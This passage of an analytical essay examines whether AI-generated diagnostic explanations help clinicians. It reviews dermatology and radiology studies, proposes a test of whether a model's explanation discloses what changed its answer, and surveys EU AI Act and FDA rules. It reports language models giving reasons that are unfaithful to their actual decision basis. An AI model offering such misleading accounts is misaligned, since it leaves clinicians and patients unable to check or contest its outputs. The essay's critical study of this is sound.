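where "text" stands for receiving a convincing explanation. An AI that is right about ten of twelve photographs has odds of 5 to 1. Suppose GPT-4V writes a convincing text for 90% of right predictions and 80% of wrong ones. The odds then rise to 5 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 5.6 to 1, and the probability that the AI is right rises from 83% to 85%. If GPT-4V argued equally well in both cases, the text should not change the reader's confidence at all.

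Those percentages are invented, but the researchers' description of the texts suggests that the true ratio is modest. The texts rarely contained made-up signs, but they often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. Many harmless moles are slightly asymmetrical, so a writer who has to justify a diagnosis of melanoma will usually find a sign to cite.

### Why physicians lost so little

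The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses from photographs of skin diseases, without a patient history or examination. Most of the photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a harmless rash), Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases.

AI raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 points on average. The gain was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7 points). The 8.1-point difference is not significant, and its confidence interval runs from 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation to 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display.

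Xu and colleagues attribute this resilience to expertise. Orson Xu says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. This is sensible, but physicians' low starting accuracy could also explain the result. Lay people were right about 70% of the time without help, so wrong advice could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. Physicians who are right in 11.5% of cases can lose at most 11.5 percentage points. If a physician mistakes Lyme disease for eczema and then switches to the AI's equally wrong suggestion of pityriasis rosea, her accuracy stays the same even though she followed bad advice.

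The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. The researchers called participants deferential if they got no image right on which the AI was wrong. Consider a physician who ignores the AI completely and has an 11.5% chance of being right about each image. The chance that she misses two such images is

$$(1-0.115)^2 \approx 0.78$$

so she would probably count as deferential without having deferred. For a lay person with an accuracy of 69.7%, the corresponding figure is about 9%. The finding that deferential people did worse before they saw any AI advice may be partly a product of this definition.

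The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. After adjustment for other differences, the share who were deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. This comparison is fairer than the one between physicians and lay people, but students who know less would also be labelled deferential more often, for the reason just given. A better test would count how often people abandoned their own diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

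The researchers also selected the physicians' images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. The classifier's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases, which gives each disease equal weight, was 47.8%, so a clinic that used it on all its patients should expect a smaller gain.

Written explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI). The result is useful if it holds up, because a physician who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

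### Who answers first

Half of the participants in each experiment gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. The other half saw the advice together with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. By the second answer, both halves had received the same information.

The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. The two halves differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, well within the range of chance. But the order may have affected deference. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in those given written explanations. Columbia DBMI quotes Orson Xu as calling this "particularly strong deference". But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so 19 points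 is about four people.

The study recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The heart-sound experiment is evidence against this order, and other research on diagnostic software found that suggestions helped when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards. The order therefore still needs testing in each setting. One practical reason to ask clinicians first is that the hospital can then record their unaided judgement and count how often the AI led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

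### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

In Xu's experiments, one model made the diagnosis and another wrote the text. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had GPT-4 do both in a test with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, entering each diagnosis as free text.

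One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning:

| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
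| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The gain of 12.2 points includes the benefit of being told a diagnosis that is usually right. Comparing the step-by-step version with the standard answer removes most of this benefit and leaves a gain of 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). However, the standard answer could also contain a short rationale. It averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step version, so the experiment mainly compared short explanations with long ones.

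The step-by-step advice was also correct in 16 of the 20 cases, and the standard advice in 15. Radiologists accepted correct step-by-step advice about nine times out of ten. If they would always have missed the additional case with the standard advice, it would add 0.9 / 20, or 4.5 percentage points, to their accuracy. If they would have solved it half of the time, it would add (0.9 − 0.5) / 20, or 2 points. By this rough estimate, between a quarter and three fifths of the 7.2 points came from better advice rather than from the explanation. The remaining 2.7 to 5.2 points are small compared with the width of the confidence interval.

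Spitzer and colleagues controlled for differences in correctness between the formats in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the standard group, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high. They also analyzed only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format. On those cases, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard answer, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list of five. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, and the list, which had been the worst of the three formats overall, was slightly better than the other two.

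The researchers point out that this restriction also excludes the cases in which the advice made the most difference. With fewer cases, the analysis could also miss a real effect. Together, the two analyses suggest that step-by-step reasoning may help, but by less than 12.2 points and perhaps by less than 7.2.

### Whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors

According to Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning works because it lets physicians check the advice and reject it when it is wrong. The record of when radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 allows a test of this:

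| | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short standard answer, so the longer reasoning did not make errors easier to catch. They rejected them far less often with the list of five diagnoses. The list seems to have made errors harder to catch, perhaps because it looks complete and discourages readers from considering other diagnoses.

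The figures for right diagnoses also suggest that radiologists did not check the explanations carefully. With step-by-step reasoning, they accepted a right diagnosis slightly more often when the explanation was faulty than when it was sound, perhaps because they recognised the diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the reasons. The numbers are small, since GPT-4's step-by-step advice was wrong in only four cases, and the cases in each row differ between formats. Still, the results fit better with the idea that detailed explanations make radiologists more likely to accept right advice than with the idea that they help radiologists spot wrong advice.

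### Whether the stated steps led to the diagnosis

When the same model produces the diagnosis and the reasons, the reasons could in principle be faithful. GPT-4 writes one word at a time, so its reasons can influence the diagnosis only if it writes them first.

In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years has a mass behind that eye and tumours elsewhere. GPT-4's step-by-step answer opens with the diagnosis, a melanoma that has spread from the eye, and then lists the reasons, so they justify a diagnosis it had already written down. The standard answer to the same case goes through the findings first and names the likely disease at the end, so it is closer to a chain of reasoning than the step-by-step answer is. Other answers in the study may be ordered differently.

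One listed reason is headed "Pathological Confirmation". The text below says surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis, but the case description does not say what the tissue examination found. A hurried reader could take the heading as proof of the diagnosis. Even reasons written before the answer may not describe what determined it. Spitzer's group cites earlier findings that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, in which case they are of little help in checking it.

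Researchers can test what influences a language model's diagnosis by changing its input. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* did this with photographs from hospital consultations and their accompanying notes. Given only the photographs, GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis in its top three in 24.65% of cases. Adding the referring clinician's note raised this to 32.24% if the note did not suggest a diagnosis, and to 46.61% if it did. For MedGemma, a smaller medical model, the three figures were 13.35%, 22.43% and 37.07%.

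The notes also introduced errors. When the researchers added a note that suggested a diagnosis, GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 23.0% of the cases it had diagnosed correctly from the photographs. The figure was 42.0% for MedGemma and 70.7% for LLaVA-Med, another medical model. A note can therefore override the diagnosis a model would have made from the photographs. The notes were real rather than experimentally altered, so these figures do not separate the effect of the suggested diagnosis from that of the other information in a note.

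Dermatologists rated the two medical models' reasoning highly for factual correctness, but those ratings do not show whether the reasoning disclosed the influence of the referring doctor's note. A model could copy the doctor's suggestion, describe a scaly red patch accurately, and still score well.

A test of faithfulness would have to connect the two parts. A hospital could run each case twice, once with the suggested diagnosis in the note and once with only that suggestion deleted, and select the cases in which the model's answer changes. In those cases the suggestion made the difference, so a faithful explanation has to mention it. The result would be

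$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose explanation credits the suggestion}}{\text{all changed answers}}$$

If the answer changed in 50 cases and the suggestion was named as a reason in 10 of the explanations, the rate would be 20%, and the other 40 explanations would have left out something that decided the answer. Some answers change from one run to the next even when the input is the same, so the test would also have to measure that variation. The test needs no access to the weights, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial model. A high rate would show only that the model's explanations include this one influence.

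### Text tied to what the model detected

Developers can also build a system whose written explanation includes part of the calculation behind its diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 3,611 images in which dermatologists had marked the characteristics they use for diagnosis. The network first predicts which characteristics are present. If it detects at least two that indicate melanoma, the system reports a melanoma, lists those characteristics and outlines them on the image.

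Under the two-characteristic rule, those characteristics are the actual reason for the diagnosis. If a dermatologist looks at the outlined area and finds that one of two listed signs is absent, she knows that the diagnosis no longer has a basis. She would learn nothing about the classifier from finding the same error in one of GPT-4V's texts. However, the list doesn't show how the characteristics were detected. The network that detects them is itself a black box and could mistake a hair or a ruler for a sign of cancer.

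In a study with 116 clinicians, average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis alone and 73.2% when explanations were added. Agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9% when clinicians saw the explanations. Neither this increase nor the accuracy gain from adding explanations was statistically significant, but clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system rose significantly. Explanations can therefore increase trust without clearly improving accuracy, even when they are faithful to the rule behind a diagnosis.

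Even experts give different reasons for the same diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues compared the characteristics chosen by two clinicians, $A$ and $B$, with the formula

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

which gives 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. If one clinician names three characteristics and another names two, and they share one, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average was 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the system. A dermatologist will therefore often meet reasons she would not have given herself, and that alone is no ground for rejecting the diagnosis.

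*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* later reported a better result with 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with AI alone and 82.7% with explanations, a significant difference, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations and 22 did the same. Together, the two studies are consistent with a small benefit to specialists. They do not show that the benefit comes from the explanations being faithful to the system's calculation, because neither study compared them with equally fluent texts unrelated to that calculation.

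## What European and American rules ask of explanations

Most hospitals buy their diagnostic software, so the law determines much of what they learn about it. For example, a supplier might sell a chest X-ray classifier that reports a probability of pneumonia and shows a Grad-CAM heat map beside it. In the European Union, the supplier must have the classifier certified as a medical device and will later also have to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In the United States, the supplier needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Neither system requires the supplier to include a heat map, and neither expressly requires proof that an included heat map is faithful to the model.

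### How the classifier comes under the AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* classifies a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the safety laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment before sale. A system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control.

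The X-ray classifier is high-risk because Annex I of the EU's AI Act lists the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a notified body (an independent certifier) to assess software that informs diagnosis. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the only devices that might escape high-risk status are a narrow group that makers may certify themselves.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices. A classifier on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those used in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

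The Act's duties for medical devices could still be reduced. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving devices to a part of Annex I whose products are exempt from most of the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the final text did not adopt this, but another firm, Osborne Clarke, describes a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make the same move through the device rules. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it may limit the Act's requirements because device law already protects patients at least as well.

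### The heat map under Articles 13 to 15

The European Commission's *Article 13* covers the supplier's duties to the deployer, here the hospital. The classifier must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give its accuracy, the known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any capability to explain the output, such as a heat map, but only "where applicable", so this requirement doesn't apply to a classifier without one.

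A heat map may help the hospital interpret the probability. But the supplier could argue that figures on how often patients with a reported probability of 80% actually have pneumonia would help more, and the article does not specify how much transparency is sufficient.

The article may still require faithfulness indirectly, because the instructions have to be correct. A supplier who writes that the coloured area shows why the model predicted pneumonia is making a claim about the model, and should have evidence for it, such as a weight test and a removal test. A cautious supplier can avoid that claim by writing that the colours "may assist review". The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, similarly forbids suppliers from advertising functions that a device does not have.

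The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system. The supplier must enable them to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account, so a heat map can help the supplier comply.

It is doubtful how much an explanation helps. In the trial by Jabbour's group, heat maps that pointed away from the disease did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model. A supplier would have a stronger case for compliance if it tested how many wrong outputs clinicians rejected, but the article does not require this test. Hospitals already have a related duty to train their staff, though the Omnibus weakened it. They must now support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

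Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. These include perturbations that reverse a diagnosis, but arguably not those that change only the heat map, since the model's diagnosis stays the same. The article also requires protection against unauthorised alteration of a system's outputs. A lawyer could argue that a heat map on the doctor's screen is an output, but this is unclear from the text.

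The Omnibus also lets a system meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on digital products. That law excludes medical devices, so the classifier's supplier cannot use this option.

### What a patient can ask for

Unlike Articles 13 and 14, the European Commission's *Article 86* gives patients a right of their own. People subject to certain decisions based on an AI system's output can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

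However, Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. An ordinary diagnostic device is high-risk through Annex I, so a patient whose X-ray the classifier misread normally has no claim under the article. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, writes that the Act gives patients a legal basis to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, and adds that many medical systems will be high-risk. This is too optimistic for most diagnostic devices, because high-risk status alone does not bring a device under Article 86.

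Annex III does list some medical uses, including assessing emergency calls, triaging emergency patients, public authorities' decisions on eligibility for health services, and risk assessment for health insurance. The Copenhagen system that listens for cardiac arrests is probably covered. The X-ray classifier might be too if an emergency department used it to decide whom to treat first. Under the Omnibus, the supplier of a system that falls under both annexes may follow the assessment procedure for medical devices.

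Article 86 is not among the postponed parts of the Act, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in the European Union's *Article 113*. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on its right to an explanation before then.

Even where the right applies, a hospital can satisfy it without a heat map. It could explain that the software reported a high probability of pneumonia, that the doctor found the same signs on the X-ray, and that these signs and the patient's fever led to the prescription. This covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A heat map alone would not be enough, because it would not show whether the doctor had followed the software or ignored it.

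Patients may also have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, notes in a commentary that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR does not already provide this right. The GDPR's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a doctor usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar finds it paradoxical that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can weaken their claim to an explanation.

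The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this gap somewhat. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A patient could argue by analogy that a classifier's output is a decision if doctors almost always follow it. In 2025 the court added that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Of the European rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring explanations to be faithful, and GPT-4V's reasons for another model's diagnosis would not meet it.

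### Software that escapes American device regulation

In the United States, an explanation can help to keep software out of device regulation altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or from equipment such as a heart monitor.
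2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that takes a patient's age, temperature and symptoms from the record and recommends a chest X-ray could qualify if it shows the guideline it applied. The doctor can then read the guideline, check the entries and reach her own conclusion.

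The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To support independent review, the agency looks for a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and its validation results, along with the patient information the software used or lacked. A list of SHAP values would provide only part of this. The revision also gives more latitude to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

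Read literally, the fourth condition requires a faithful explanation, because a doctor cannot review the basis of a recommendation if the explanation gives a different one. But suppliers may decide for themselves that their software is exempt, so the FDA may never see the explanation.

The X-ray classifier fails the first condition because it analyses an image, and adding a heat map does not change that. Prescience, the system that predicts low blood oxygen during surgery, would probably fail it too, because it uses signals from monitors. A melanoma app for lay people would fail two conditions, because it analyses photographs and its users are not health professionals.

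### The classifier before the FDA

Because the classifier is a device, the FDA assigns it to a class with its own rules, and a heat map can affect which class applies. One class covers triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans and by definition does not mark or highlight a location in the original image. Another covers software that reports to clinicians whether a finding is present, where it is and what it looks like. A classifier that displays a heat map as part of its diagnosis fits the second class better.

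The rules for that class require testing the software alone and testing whether readers do better with its help. This goes beyond Articles 13 and 14, which do not require evidence that an explanation improves anyone's reading. But comparing readers with and without the whole product does not show what the heat map contributed. Nor does it show whether the map is faithful, since an unfaithful map can still help readers.

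In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. The regulators ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations and, when available, its logic. They define explainability as the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way a person can understand. This definition assumes that an explanation gives the device's own logic, but the principles are not binding and include no test of whether it does.

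Since 2023, US federal law has required makers of connected medical devices to show how they will deal with security vulnerabilities. This should protect radiographs on their way to the classifier, but the law does not specifically require suppliers to test whether someone could manipulate the heat map.

| Rule | Does it apply to the classifier? | What the heat map does for compliance | Is proof about the heat map required? |
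|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | From August 2028 | May help; the instructions must describe it | Only indirectly, because the instructions must be correct |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From August 2028 | May help | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | From August 2028 | Nothing | Possibly of resistance to manipulation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Normally not | Nothing | No |
| US exemption for decision support | No, because it analyses images | Nothing | No |
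| US device classes | Yes | Can change the class | Of benefit to readers, for the product as a whole |
| US cybersecurity law | If it is a connected device | Nothing | Not specifically |

### What the consensus guidance adds

*FUTURE-AI*, a guideline that Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, goes further than any of these laws. In it, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on six principles for medical AI: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

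Under the guideline, developers should first establish with the intended users whether they need an explanation, and what kind. They should then evaluate any explanation both with computational tests and with users, looking for weaknesses such as sensitivity to noise or adversarial attacks and a tendency to make users overconfident. A supplier that followed the guideline would have to test the classifier's heat map for faithfulness and resistance to manipulation. But the guideline is voluntary, so a hospital that wants these tests has to ask for them in its purchase contract.

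Suppliers now publish far less than this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices. About 47% did not report the study design, 53% omitted the size of the training sample, and 95.5% gave no demographic information. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices for transparency, with an average of 3.3 out of 17.

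The FDA may have seen more in confidential applications, but these gaps are a problem for those who want validation to replace explanations. A hospital cannot judge whether a classifier suits its patients if it doesn't know which patients the supplier tested it on.

### Whether the law should require explanations

One argument against a legal duty to provide explanations is that suppliers would meet it with whatever is cheapest, such as a Grad-CAM map or a few lines from a language model. If the law required only that an explanation exist, an unfaithful one would satisfy it. Amann and colleagues cite a warning that vendors could "fairwash" their systems with explanations that reflect the model accurately but leave out the parts that would lower trust. A test of faithfulness might not detect this, since what the explanation includes would be true.

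Amann's group also reports that the European Commission's expert group on AI took a middle position. It regarded explainability as useful but not necessary, as long as systems without it offer other forms of transparency, such as documentation of their data and open communication about their limits.

Consumer advocates argue the opposite. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, warns that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they do not know why it was taken. BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and wants explanations given under it to be good enough for people to contest decisions. A patient who cannot find out what role the software played may not know there is anything to contest.

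The two sides partly mean different things by "explanation". In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) list questions that a patient might reasonably ask after an AI-assisted diagnosis, such as how good the AI is, whether its developers validated it on people like the patient, which alternatives the doctor considered, and why the doctor followed the AI's advice. The patient can't get any of these answers from a heat map, but could get them from the doctor and the supplier's documentation.

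Ploug and Holm also observe that doctors compare possible diseases when they make a diagnosis, which most AI systems do not explicitly do. A patient who asks why the doctor suspects pneumonia and not heart failure wants to know what counts against heart failure, and a Grad-CAM map for pneumonia does not show this. Their claim that current methods explain the system in general and not the individual output is less convincing, because LIME and Grad-CAM explain individual outputs.

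They conclude that some requests for an explanation are attempts to contest the diagnosis, and that explaining the model only partly meets that need. Suppose a risk score puts a patient in a high-risk group because her record wrongly lists diabetes. To contest it, she needs a list of the entries the software used, which would reveal the mistake without any attributions. If the software misread her X-ray, a second radiologist's opinion would help her more than a heat map.

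Ankolekar wants to judge explanations by whether patients can use them. She suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that confidence means, where it performs poorly, and which alternatives exist. Even this may not help everyone, since 22% to 58% of people in the EU report difficulty with health information.

Lawmakers could give patients these facts without requiring heat maps. They could also make explanations optional but require suppliers who offer one to publish how they tested it. Suppliers would then have less reason to add a decorative heat map, and patients would lose little, because a heat map doesn't show most of what they need to know to contest a diagnosis.
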